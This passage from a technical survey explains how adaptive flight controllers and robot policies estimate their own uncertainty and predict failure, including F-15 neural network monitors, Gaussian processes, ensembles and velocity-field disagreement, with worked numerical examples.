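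Kramer and colleagues tested the method on a curve with training inputs between −1 and 1. They set the density threshold at the lowest value found at any training point, and the network signalled extrapolation below −1.1 and above 0.99, close to the true limits. When they added noise that grew from left to right, the error bar widened to match. In a simulated chemical reactor with 114 training examples, the 95 percent band contained all of them, although about six should have fallen outside. One reason may be that the band came from errors on held-out examples, and a network usually fits its training examples better. The method also assumes that errors near each unit are independent, follow a normal distribution and average zero, which Kramer and colleagues concede may not be completely accurate.

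These networks had stopped learning, whereas the earlier F-15 network, a Dynamic Cell Structure, adds and moves neurons as data arrive. Each neuron represents a location in the data, and neighbouring neurons are connected. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) collected the statistics for this network's validity index during adaptation instead of from a fixed training set. *Predicting with Confidence*, by Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2005), defines this version of the index as an estimated confidence interval for each output. In experiments with the F-15 system, Liu found that the index indicated poor fits where data were sparse or learning was inadequate.

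An error recorded while a neuron was in one place is little help in estimating the error in the region it moves to later, and errors from before a failure may not reflect how the aircraft behaves afterward. Keeping old errors for too long makes the index slow to react, but discarding them quickly keeps *n_h* small and the limits wide.

### A boundary around familiar data

The West Virginia group also placed a novelty detector at the network's input. The detector uses support vector data description, which needs no examples of failure. It draws a boundary around data from normal flight and measures how far new data fall outside it.

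In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains all the training points. The centre is a weighted average of the points, *a* = Σ_i α_i*x_i*, with weights that add up to 1. Most of the weights turn out to be zero, so only the points on the boundary matter. Flight data rarely form a ball, so Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, measure similarity with a bell curve, *K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*s*²). This lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. The detector accepts a new point *z* if

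1 − 2 Σ_i α_i*K*(*z*, *x_i*) + Σ_i Σ_j α_iα_j*K*(*x_i*, *x_j*) ≤ *R*²

where *R* is the sphere's radius, measured in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the width *s*. With two training points, at 0 and 1, each weighted one half, and *s* = 1, *R*² is 0.32. The detector accepts a new point at 0.5, which scores 0.13, and rejects one at 2, which scores 1.30. With *s* = 0.3, *R*² is 0.50 but the point at 0.5 scores 1.38, so the detector rejects it even though it lies midway between the two training points. Designers must also choose how far outside the boundary a point may lie before it counts as novel, and Liu and colleagues advise testing that threshold separately for each application.

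Liu and colleagues drew a boundary around data from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight (800 points) and tested it on two failures, a left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees and a right aileron that lost half its surface. The novelty measure rose to its highest values after each failure, and rose further for the damaged aileron. The measure is scaled like a probability, but they calculated it from distance to the boundary and did not check it against observed frequencies.

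Speed was an obstacle at first because the number of steps grew in proportion to *n*³ for *n* training points. Liu reduced this to *n*^(3/2) log *n* by splitting the data, solving the parts and combining the results. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the number of steps from about 500 million to a few hundred thousand.

Gusts and sensor glitches produce novel data that can spoil an adapting network's learning, so it makes sense to keep such data out. Data from a damaged aircraft are just as novel, but the network needs them to adapt. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) separates the two by how novel the data are and how long they stay novel. It reports that this method filtered out brief disturbances and detected failures. However, measuring duration takes time, and a network that has to help within a few seconds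 has little to spare.

### Whether the learning is settling down

A Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity in a stability proof, is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If engineers can prove that it always falls, a system that starts close enough will approach that state. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, derived such proofs for several kinds of network, including the Dynamic Cell Structure and the Sigma-Pi network. The proofs apply when the data come from an unchanging source, but a failure changes the source.

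For changing data, the group calculated similar quantities in operation and checked whether they fell. Mladenovski (2004), in *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems*, lists the four monitors. Each measures the distance from a new data point to part of the network:

- the closest neuron
- the second closest neuron
- the neurons connected to the closest one, on average
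- a set of neurons further away in the network, on average

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, all four were low until the stabilator jammed, then jumped. They returned almost to zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds. Recovery took longer with the damaged aileron.

A monitor that behaves like a Lyapunov function gives weaker assurance than a proof, because it shows only that the distances have been falling, and they could still rise at the next reading. If the software that estimates how the aircraft responds is faulty, the neurons can also settle on the wrong values and still bring all four monitors to zero. Yerramalla therefore treats stability as a "heuristic measure of correctness". The dissertation also measures the trade-off between detecting instability and raising false alarms, and gives a way to use the size of a disturbance to predict how many learning cycles the network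 will need to settle again.

The right monitor depends on how the network learns. Some versions of the F-15 network train on one new point in every control cycle. Liu and colleagues recommend the stability monitors for these versions because the monitors react to rapid changes. Other versions collect data in a buffer and train on a batch. The stability monitors work poorly for these, and the 2006 paper uses the validity index instead.

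### Combining four monitors into one number

Four traces are hard to read in an emergency, so Mladenovski used two methods to combine them into one confidence measure. Both methods first divide each monitor's reading by that monitor's largest reading so far, which puts every reading between 0 and 1.

One method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence in which a source can assign part of its belief to a proposition and leave the rest uncommitted. Mladenovski assigned a monitor's scaled reading *x* to the proposition that the network represents the data poorly, and 1 − *x* to the proposition that it can be trusted. This left no belief uncommitted, so the scheme doesn't use the theory's main advantage, the ability to represent ignorance.

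Dempster's original rule combines two readings *x* and *y* as

*xy* / (*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*))

Two readings of 0.8 give 0.94. This is reasonable when two independent witnesses agree, but the four monitors all measure distances within the same network, so their agreement adds little. Mladenovski therefore used a variant by Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher, which raises each product to a power *n*:

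(*xy*)ⁿ / ((*xy*)ⁿ + ((1 − *x*)(1 − *y*))ⁿ)

With *n* = 0.5, two readings of 0.8 give 0.8. Mladenovski chose 0.5 as a neutral value because the degree of dependence between the monitors was unknown.

The result of this rule depends on the order in which the readings are combined. At *n* = 0.5, each new reading has as much influence as all the earlier ones together. Readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.55 if the 0.9 comes last and 0.29 if the 0.1 comes last. Mladenovski proved that sorting the readings in ascending and descending order always gives the highest and lowest results, and reported both. Subtracting these from 1 gives a confidence between 0.45 and 0.71 in this example. A wide range means that the monitors disagree.

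The other method uses fuzzy rules, which work with overlapping categories such as "good", "normal" and "bad" instead of sharp limits. Three categories for each of four monitors give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and a rule assigns each combination a confidence from "very low" to "very high". The software combines the results of the rules that apply into one number.

The tests used nine runs of the university's F-15 simulator with 20 readings a second.

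| Simulated condition | Confidence by Murphy's rule | Confidence by fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator stuck at 0 degrees | Both limits fell and the gap widened | Similar fall |
| Left stabilator stuck at +3 degrees | Very large fall; about 3 seconds to recover | Very low; about 3 seconds to recover |
| Left stabilator stuck at −3 degrees | About 0.7, with a gap of about 0.2 | About 0.7 |
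| Right aileron stuck at +3 degrees | Between about 0.7 and 0.9 | Slight fall |
| Right aileron stuck at −3 degrees | Between 0.8 and 0.9 for about half a second | Similar fall |
| Half of left stabilator missing | Below 0.4, with a gap of up to 0.4; about 3 seconds to recover | Large fall |
| Half of right aileron missing | Small, brief fall | Small, brief fall |
| No failure (two runs) | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

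The combined measure dropped in all seven failures, but only slightly in some. An alarm set to trigger when the lower limit fell below 0.75 would have missed the aileron stuck at −3 degrees. Two runs without a failure, each about ten seconds long in the plots, are far too few to estimate its false alarm rate. The fuzzy method may also look better than it is, because Mladenovski chose the shapes of its categories and its blending method after comparing results on these same runs.

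The result for the missing half of the aileron is puzzling because Liu and colleagues simulated the same damage, and their monitors took longer to recover from it than from the stabilator stuck at 3 degrees. In Mladenovski's runs, the stabilator had a much larger effect than the aileron. The scaling may explain part of the difference. A Dynamic Cell Structure usually has very large errors when it starts to learn, and dividing by the largest error so far makes every later error look small. The same failure would then produce a different confidence depending on how large the network's early errors were.

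The combined value is therefore a health score. A value of 0.7 means that the latest data fit the network somewhat badly, compared with the worst fit since learning began. It doesn't mean a 70 percent chance that the correction is right or that the aircraft will land safely. A large drop shows that the network has a lot to relearn, but a small drop can be the proper response to a failure that leaves little to learn.

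### Gaussian processes and the evidence from real flight

Later designs built the uncertainty estimate into the controller. *Bayesian Nonparametric Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, by Chowdhary, Kingravi and colleagues, addresses a weakness of adaptive controllers that use radial basis functions. Designers usually place these functions in advance to cover the region where they expect the aircraft to operate. Outside that region hardly any of them respond, and the network can no longer correct the aircraft's behaviour. Chowdhary and colleagues replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses the data collected so far to predict a value and a variance for any input.

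That variance can serve as the controller's measure of self-confidence, since it is small where the controller has data and grows elsewhere. However, like the Bayesian band for a linear network, the variance with fixed settings depends on where the data lie and not on how well the predictions match them. If an aircraft collects a hundred readings at one speed and attitude and then loses part of a wing, the variance there stays small even though the readings describe the undamaged aircraft. For its self-confidence to be reliable after damage, the controller has to discard old data or check its recent errors.

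A consistency monitor makes that check directly by comparing the adaptive controller's output with an independent prediction of what it should be. The prediction can come from a Bayesian regression on recent flight data, and the monitor can then report the probability that the discrepancy is tolerable. Unlike the width of a band, this probability drops when the controller and the prediction disagree. For example, if the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the designer tolerates a discrepancy of 0.59, the probability is about 0.90 when the two differ by 0.2 and 0.24 when they differ by 0.8.

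The F-15 scores have been tested less in flight than the networks they describe. Both networks flew on the aircraft, and Williams reports results for the Dynamic Cell Structure in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*. But the results above for the Confidence Tool come from Simulink and a ground simulator, and those for the novelty detector, the stability monitors and the combined measure come from the university's simulator. These results don't show how well the scores work with real sensor noise, turbulence or a flight computer's time limits.

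Mühlegg, Raffler and Holzapfel (2016) tested a consistency monitor in real flight on a much smaller aircraft, as described in *Quadcopter flight test results of a consistency monitoring algorithm for adaptive controllers*. They developed it because the limits that a Lyapunov proof places on an aircraft's motion are conservative and seldom known. An aircraft could stay within them and still exceed what its structure can bear. According to a German Research Foundation (DFG) summary, *Indirect Computation of Robustness and Performance Guarantees for Adaptive Controllers*, the monitoring methods from a later project can provide guarantees of an adaptive controller's operational safety. The summary describes them as a possible "stepping stone towards certification".

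## Estimating predictive uncertainty for a trained controller

Engineers have more time to work on the uncertainty estimate for a frozen network than for an adapting one, because they can prepare it before the controller enters service. The control loop then only has to evaluate it. Researchers developed most of the methods for networks that output a single number, such as a steering angle, and they are easiest to understand there.

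### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes predictions from similarity. Its kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′), compares two inputs and returns 1 if they are identical and a value near 0 if they are very different. Let the matrix *K* hold the similarities between all pairs of the *n* training inputs, and let the vector *κ* hold the similarities between a new input and each training input. If *y* lists the training outputs, σ² is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix, then

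prediction = *κ*ᵀ(*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*y*

variance = 1 − *κ*ᵀ(*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*κ*

This variance is epistemic, and adding σ² gives the variance of a new measurement. With a single training input and σ² = 0.001, the formula reduces to 1 − *κ*²/1.001. The variance is about 0.001 at the training input, 0.63 where the similarity *κ* is 0.61, and almost 1 where *κ* is 0.01.

Inverting the matrix takes about *n*³ operations, where *n* is the number of training inputs, but engineers do this only once. Each control step then needs about *n*² multiplications, or 100 million for 10,000 training inputs, which is a light load for a graphics processor (GPU). Measuring similarity is harder, because two camera images of the same road can differ in almost every pixel if the sun comes out between them. Current versions therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the controller's network computes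 from each input.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) applied this to SmolVLA in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. SmolVLA is a vision-language-action policy, a controller that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position into arm movements. They left the policy frozen and calculated only the variance, which needs no training outputs. The variance ranked ten simulated household tasks by success rate about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 respectively.

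However, counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether a score can identify the tasks that the training data covered. A score that can do this is still useful for new tasks, which have no demonstrations to count. Within a task, the better of the two versions ranked a random failure above a random success only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 79 percent in a separate experiment with altered images and instructions.

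As in adaptive controllers, a small variance shows only that the data included similar inputs. The embedding can also obscure an important difference between inputs. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 centimetres, one version performed no better than chance, probably because only eight of the 2,888 numbers in its embedding described the robot's state. A separate Gaussian process on those eight numbers distinguished the faulty readings perfectly.

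### Networks that predict their own error

A network can have a second output, *s*², for the variance of its own error. Training then minimises

loss = ½ ln *s*² + (*y* − μ)² / (2*s*²)

where μ is the predicted command and *y* the recorded one. For an error of 2 degrees, the loss is 2.0 if *s* is 1 degree, 1.2 if *s* is 2 degrees and 1.5 if *s* is 4 degrees, so it is lowest when *s* matches the actual error. Both outputs come from the same pass through the network, so the extra cost is negligible.

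This variance is aleatoric. It can reflect, for example, that human drivers' steering angles vary more at junctions than on straight roads. The loss does not constrain *s* where there are no training data, so *s* may be small where the network is most likely to be wrong. On a steering task, *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) reported that a network trained this way predicted good variances but less accurate angles, while an ensemble predicted more accurate angles but gave poorer uncertainty estimates.

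*LM-X* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts uncertainty along with its actions. A sudden rise in uncertainty, rather than a high level, triggers an early warning of failure. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 10 percent of successful runs, the warning came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure across seven real-world tasks.

Evidential networks try to obtain epistemic uncertainty from a single pass as well. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances:

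command = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν is supposed to act like a count of the observations supporting the prediction, but the data don't determine it. The fit term of the loss depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 3, the pairs ν = 1, β = 2 and ν = 3, β = 3 fit equally well, yet the epistemic variance is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Which pair training favors depends on a penalty term that the designer adds to the loss, so the epistemic variance partly reflects the designer's choice. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) list a version of this method for text-generating networks among those that mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty.

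### Uncertainty about the weights

The Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could move from their trained values before the fit to the training data became noticeably worse. It uses the curvature matrix *H*, which describes how steeply the training loss rises in each direction. If *g* lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight, then

variance = *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

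This has the same form as the error bar for the adapting F-15 network, with *g* in place of φ and *H*⁻¹ in place of Σ. It measures epistemic uncertainty, and designers add a noise variance to account for aleatoric uncertainty. Each control step needs one pass through the network and one gradient calculation, or only a small matrix product if the designer treats just the last layer's weights as uncertain.

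The main obstacle to using a Laplace approximation is the size of the network's curvature matrix. SmolVLA has 550 million weights, so its full matrix would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries. Engineers therefore usually restrict the method to the last layer and often keep only the matrix's diagonal. Even this restricted version took Römer and colleagues about five hours per fit, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second policy on the same GPU. Disagreement with the second policy also tracked task success much better than disagreement with a policy drawn from the Laplace approximation. The approximation covers only weights close to those of one trained network and misses quite different sets of weights that fit the data equally well.

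Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons. If engineers leave it on in operation, *T* passes over the same input give different outputs *y*₁ to *y_T*, with mean *ȳ*:

variance = (1/*T*) Σ_t (*y_t* − *ȳ*)²

The usual justification for Monte Carlo dropout is that a network with dropout before every weight layer approximates a deep Gaussian process. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End-to-End Control* (2018) applies this argument to steering. The method gives a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty and requires *T* forward passes per control step.

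The size of an uncertainty estimate from dropout depends on the dropout rate as well as on the data. Suppose one neuron contributes 4 degrees to a steering angle, and the software scales up the remaining neurons to keep the average the same. Switching the neuron off 10 percent of the time produces a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees. Switching it off 20 percent of the time produces 2.0 degrees, even though the weights and the training data are the same.

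Dropout was a standard way to estimate uncertainty in small steering networks. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* compared it with ensembles on more than 250 failures in a driving simulator. Both methods gave warnings several seconds before a failure, and the ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. These 2024 results are for networks that output a single steering angle. Large robot policies usually start from a pretrained network, and Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that dropout is hard to apply to a network trained without it. Random changes to the weights now serve much the same purpose.

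### An ensemble worked by hand

In an ensemble of *M* networks, each network *m* predicts a command μ_m and may also predict a noise variance *s_m*². The ensemble's command is the average of the μ_m, and

total variance = average of the *s_m*² + variance of the μ_m

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. Each control step needs *M* forward passes, and the computer has to hold *M* networks in memory.

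*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) used a simulator that limits steering to 25 degrees either way. Suppose five networks output steering angles of 3.8, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.2 degrees in that simulator. Their mean is 5.0 degrees, and the squared differences from the mean add up to 3.2. Dividing by five gives a variance of 0.64, or a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees. If each network also predicts a noise variance of 0.36, the total variance is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 1 degree.

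Now suppose that roadworks have shifted the lane, and all five networks follow the old painted line because that was right in every training recording. They output 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees, but the correct command is 9. The standard deviation is 0.06 degrees, so the epistemic term is far smaller than before, even though the error is 4 degrees and the command is now dangerous.

Most real cases fall between these two. If each network's error averages zero with variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then on average

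variance of the μ_m = *v*(1 − ρ)(*M* − 1)/*M*

squared error of the ensemble's command = *v*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*)

For five networks with *v* = 4 and independent errors, the variance between their predictions is 3.2 and the squared error of their average is 0.8, so the ensemble overestimates its error. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.32 while the squared error rises to 3.68. Using 100 networks would only reduce the squared error to 3.60. An engineer who finds that the networks make the same mistakes should therefore change the training data or the type of network before adding more networks.

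### Policies with more than one good action

Many recent robot policies output an action chunk, a sequence of up to about 50 future movements. They start with random numbers and refine them step by step, so a different random start can produce a different chunk. The demonstrations used for training often show several ways to do the same task, which gives the distribution of chunks several peaks. Variance is a poor measure of uncertainty for such a distribution, as in the earlier example of the robot and the post.

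The entropy score in Römer and colleagues' 2025 paper on failure prediction reduces this problem. It sorts sampled actions into bins, calculates the entropy for each future movement separately, and adds up the results over the chunk, because estimating the entropy of whole chunks would require far too many samples. If eight sampled actions all fall in one bin, the entropy is 0 bits. If four go left and four go right, it is 1 bit, and if all eight fall in different bins, it is 3 bits. Actions split between two options therefore score much lower than widely scattered actions, but still higher than actions that all agree.

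Entropy can also miss epistemic uncertainty. All the samples come from the same weights, so their scatter mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and eight tightly clustered actions score zero even if all of them are wrong. Keller and colleagues found that entropy can still correlate with gaps in the training data by coincidence. When seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, the policy's actions happened to be more scattered on those seven, and entropy correlated at 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21.

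*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses separate components to choose actions and detect unfamiliar situations. The first predicts how far each sampled action chunk will be from what a human expert did, and the robot executes the chunk with the smallest predicted deviation. The second measures how far the policy's internal state is from its usual range, and can pause the robot. The first component relies on the demonstrations being a good reference. For example, if the expert passed a post on the left, an equally safe route on the right counts as a large deviation.

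### Velocity-field disagreement

The 2026 method by Römer and colleagues measures disagreement between policies without counting choices that the policies share. It applies to policies that use flow matching, a common way of generating action chunks. Such a policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns it into a finished chunk, usually in ten steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the unfinished chunk should change.

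The method follows one policy along this path. At each partly generated chunk, it also calculates the velocity a second policy would give and squares the difference between the two velocities. Suppose two identical policies each pass the post half a metre to the left or right, independently and with equal probability. If a monitor compares one finished action from each, the actions will be a metre apart half the time, so the average disagreement will be 0.5 metres. But identical policies give equal velocities at the same partly generated chunk, so their velocity-field disagreement is zero.

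The mathematical argument starts from a standard definition. Let *p*₁ to *p_M* be the distributions over chunks that *M* policies predict for the same observation, and let *p̄* be their average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Then

epistemic uncertainty ≈ (1/*M*) Σ_i KL(*p_i* ‖ *p̄*)

If the policies agree, this is zero however many peaks the distributions have. The average *p̄* is awkward to work with, but the divergence from an average can't exceed the average of the divergences:

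KL(*p_i* ‖ *p̄*) ≤ (1/*M*) Σ_j KL(*p_i* ‖ *p_j*)

The average divergence between pairs of policies is therefore an upper bound. Römer and colleagues then prove that, under certain smoothness conditions,

KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₂) = ∫₀¹ [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × E‖*u*₁(*x_s*) − *u*₂(*x_s*)‖² d*s*

Here *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk), *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two policies' velocities, *x_s* is a partly denoised chunk on the first policy's path, and E is an average over random starts. Both policies start from the same noise, so the divergence between their distributions starts at zero, and the integral adds up its growth as the velocities differ. The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) is 0.11 at *s* = 0.1 and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so disagreement counts far more when the chunk is nearly finished.

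The bound is approximate because it uses a few policies in place of every policy the data would support, and a few steps in place of the integral. It can also be very loose. With two policies, the formula for epistemic uncertainty can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), but the divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means four units apart is 8. The score is therefore better for ranking situations by uncertainty than for measuring it.

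If the score reflects missing knowledge, new demonstrations should help most where it is high. Römer and colleagues used the score to choose which simulated demonstrations to add, and SmolVLA's success rate reached 67.1 percent, compared with 54.6 percent when demonstrations were chosen at random. Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a smaller gain, with 61.9 percent compared with 54.7 percent.

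For failure detection, Römer and colleagues normally used two policies, which they trained separately in the simplest task and fine-tuned from the same pretrained network in the others. A shared starting point saves a great deal of computing but may make shared errors more likely. They tested the score in three settings:

- Push-T, a simulation in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target
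- LIBERO-Plus, simulated household tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, background, object layout, sensor noise or the robot's starting position
- a real robot arm that placed a bowl, stacked a bowl or put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background

They compared it with four other scores. The entropy score and STAC, which measures whether successive chunks are consistent, are based on the actions. Random network distillation and logpZO detect unfamiliar observations. They set each score's alarm threshold using 10 or 20 successful runs per task. They evaluated the scores by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm.

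| Setting | Test runs | Balanced accuracy of velocity-field disagreement | Best other score | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 200 | 64% | 55% (STAC and entropy) | 38% | 89% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 1,800 | 79% | 75% (entropy) | 92% | 66% |
| Real robot | 152 | 73% | 70% (logpZO) | 60% | 87% |
| Average | | 72% | 64% (logpZO) | | |

The reported gain of 8 percentage points is the difference between averages of 72 and 64 percent. Against the best alternative in each setting, the gain was 9 points in Push-T but only 4 in LIBERO-Plus and 3 on the real robot. On the drawer task, logpZO did better than velocity-field disagreement, at 71 percent to 60, and velocity-field disagreement caught only 30 percent of the failures.

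How early a method detects failures also matters for safety. On the real robot, velocity-field disagreement detected failures after about half the length of the longest run on average, and logpZO after about 14 percent. However, logpZO raised false alarms on about half of the successful runs. A designer might reasonably prefer logpZO if failures would be severe and switching to the fallback causes little disruption.

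### Perturbing one policy instead of training two

Lee and Har avoid a second training run by making small random changes to one policy's weights. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* inputs, a changed copy is

*W* + (σ/√*d*) × *AB*ᵀ

where *A* and *B* are random matrices with only 64 columns each, and σ sets the size of the change. Two narrow matrices take much less memory than a full matrix of changes. Lee and Har ran the original policy and four changed copies from the same random start, and used the variance of the resulting actions as the score. They kept each set of random changes fixed throughout a run so that the score wouldn't fluctuate for no reason. The robot executes only the original policy's actions.

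The perturbation score, which is computed by varying the policy's weights, was tested on 6,000 simulated runs in 12 groups, with changes to the positions of objects, their appearance or the surroundings. On average, it ranked a failure above a success 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for entropy and 81.4 percent for the variance of repeated samples from the unchanged policy. It beat repeated sampling in all 12 groups, which is good evidence that varying the weights adds information. But entropy did better than the perturbation score in six of the 12, despite its theoretical faults. Scattered actions can precede a failure whatever their cause, so a failure detector can benefit from a signal that reflects more than epistemic uncertainty.

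The method needs no training, but σ must be tuned. The best value was 0.6 for the simulated robot and 0.1 for the real one. On the real robot, a σ of 0.3 ranked failures above successes only 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose σ using 30 runs that included ten failures, so a developer without recorded failures would need another way to choose it. In the final test, the robot had to pick up a black cup after training on a green one. The perturbation score had a balanced accuracy of 82.5 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for random network distillation. The test covered only one task and one new object, so random network distillation may have done better simply because unfamiliarity was a good guide to failure in this case.

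Römer and colleagues also tried replacing their second policy with a randomly altered copy of the first. On the real-robot runs, balanced accuracy fell from 73 to 68 percent, still well above entropy's 54 percent. Adding too much noise to the part that processes images and language pushed balanced accuracy below 46 percent. Lee and Har used different policies and tasks, so the accuracy figures don't show which form of perturbation is better.

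### What fits in a control loop

The F-15's learning rule ran 80 times a second, which leaves 12.5 milliseconds for each step. A network that is fast enough for a control loop will still be fast enough with a learned variance or an evidential output. A last-layer Laplace variance adds little computation. Dropout and ensembles multiply the computation because they need several passes, although a GPU can run several at once. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used 64 dropout passes in a simulator but only 16 on a small physical car, which processed about 20 images a second, or one every 50 milliseconds.

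The most useful timings for larger policies come from Römer and colleagues, who ran a real-robot policy on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop GPU. The policy alone takes 170 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions.

| Comparison policies | Steps compared | Chunks sampled | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three more trained policies | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| One more trained policy | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
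| One more trained policy | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| One more trained policy | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One randomly altered copy | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

An altered copy avoids a training run but saves hardly any time in operation, because it still has to process the images and the instruction. Lee and Har report no run times, but their five variants also need several passes for each chunk.

Keller and colleagues' Gaussian process probably needs the least computation of the epistemic methods for such policies, since one version uses embeddings that the policy already computes. Scoring 500 situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time, compared with 38.8 minutes for velocity-field disagreement. However, they timed the full disagreement calculation, which follows both policies' paths. The shorter version in the table above follows only the acting policy's path, so the saving on a running robot is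 smaller than this nearly fifty-fold difference.

Whether a method is fast enough also depends on how often the policy plans. The real robot carried out 15 movements a second and planned a new chunk after every 15, so it had one second between plans. Even the slowest option in the table fits within that time, taking 421 milliseconds including the policy itself. But the score also updates only once a second. If someone knocks the bowl over just after the robot has taken its images, the robot takes its next images almost a second later, and with one extra policy the new score arrives about 0.26 seconds after that. Planning after every movement would leave 67 milliseconds per plan, which is too short even for the policy alone.

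## Estimating the chance that the task will end safely

Engineers fit a fallback controller to prevent collisions and dropped loads, but most of the scores described so far concern a single command or chunk of movements. Accuracy per command doesn't determine how many runs succeed. Suppose a robot issues 500 commands per run and one command in 1,000 is badly wrong. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the run, about 61 percent of runs succeed (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If the errors instead come ten at a time, and only in the one run in 20 when the floor is wet, 95 percent succeed. The success rate could be higher still if the robot can recover from most errors.

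A robot can also fail while confident at every step, for example by moving back and forth without making progress, as Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroundControl*. Their score tracks a navigating robot's distance to its goal. A Kalman filter predicts the next distance from recent progress, and the score rises when the robot departs from the prediction, reverses its moves or takes detours. On 300 simulated navigation tasks, the score ranked failed runs above successful ones almost perfectly. This is partly because a quarter of its weight goes to the share of the original distance that remains at the end, and a run counts as a success if it ends within a metre of the target. The ranking therefore shows that the score can recognise a failed run afterwards, but is little evidence of how early it could give a warning.

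A competence score has to predict how the task will end. Designers have based such scores on a planner's model of the task, a safety proof, forecasts of camera images, or recordings of earlier runs.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework for judging whether an autonomous system is up to a task, mainly before it starts. They designed it for systems that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward at each step. Their running example is a delivery truck that has to reach its destination while avoiding a motorcycle gang. The framework has five factors:

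- Outcome assessment: how far the results of the current plan are likely to exceed or fall short of what the user will accept.
- Solver quality: how good the planning software's plan is, compared with what a trusted planner would achieve.
- Model quality: how well the model and its data match the real world.
- Alignment quality: how well the system's objectives capture what the user wants.
- Past experience: how the system has performed before.

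Israelsen and colleagues have implemented only the first two. For outcome assessment, let *R* be the total reward from a run and *R*_min the lowest total that the user will accept. Many simulated runs of the plan give two averages:

upside = average of max(*R* − *R*_min, 0)

downside = average of max(*R*_min − *R*, 0)

The score depends on the ratio of upside to downside. That ratio has no upper limit, so Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, convert it to a fixed scale, such as −1 to +1, with a logistic function. One function of this kind simplifies to

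score = (upside − downside) / (upside + downside)

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated deliveries earn 50 points each and the other 20 lose 100 points each. If the user will accept any total above zero, the upside is 0.8 × 50 = 40, the downside is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the score is (40 − 20)/(40 + 20), or 0.33. If the user demands at least 25 points from the same truck and plan, the upside falls to 20, the downside rises to 25, and the score becomes −0.11.

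The score is therefore not a probability of success, and it can look reassuring even when a rare outcome is terrible. If 99 out of 100 deliveries earn 50 points each and one ends in a crash that loses 1,000, the upside is 49.5, the downside is 10 and the score is 0.66. Few people would accept a truck that crashes on one trip in 100. To estimate the chance of a safe ending, a designer can count the crashes in the same simulations and report their frequency separately.

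A truck's computer may have too little time to find a good plan, so the solver quality score rates the plan against what a better planner would likely achieve. Engineers can run a slower, trusted planner on many sample maps beforehand and train a model to predict how well that planner would do on a new map. The score is low if the truck's own plan is expected to do much worse than the trusted planner's predicted result.

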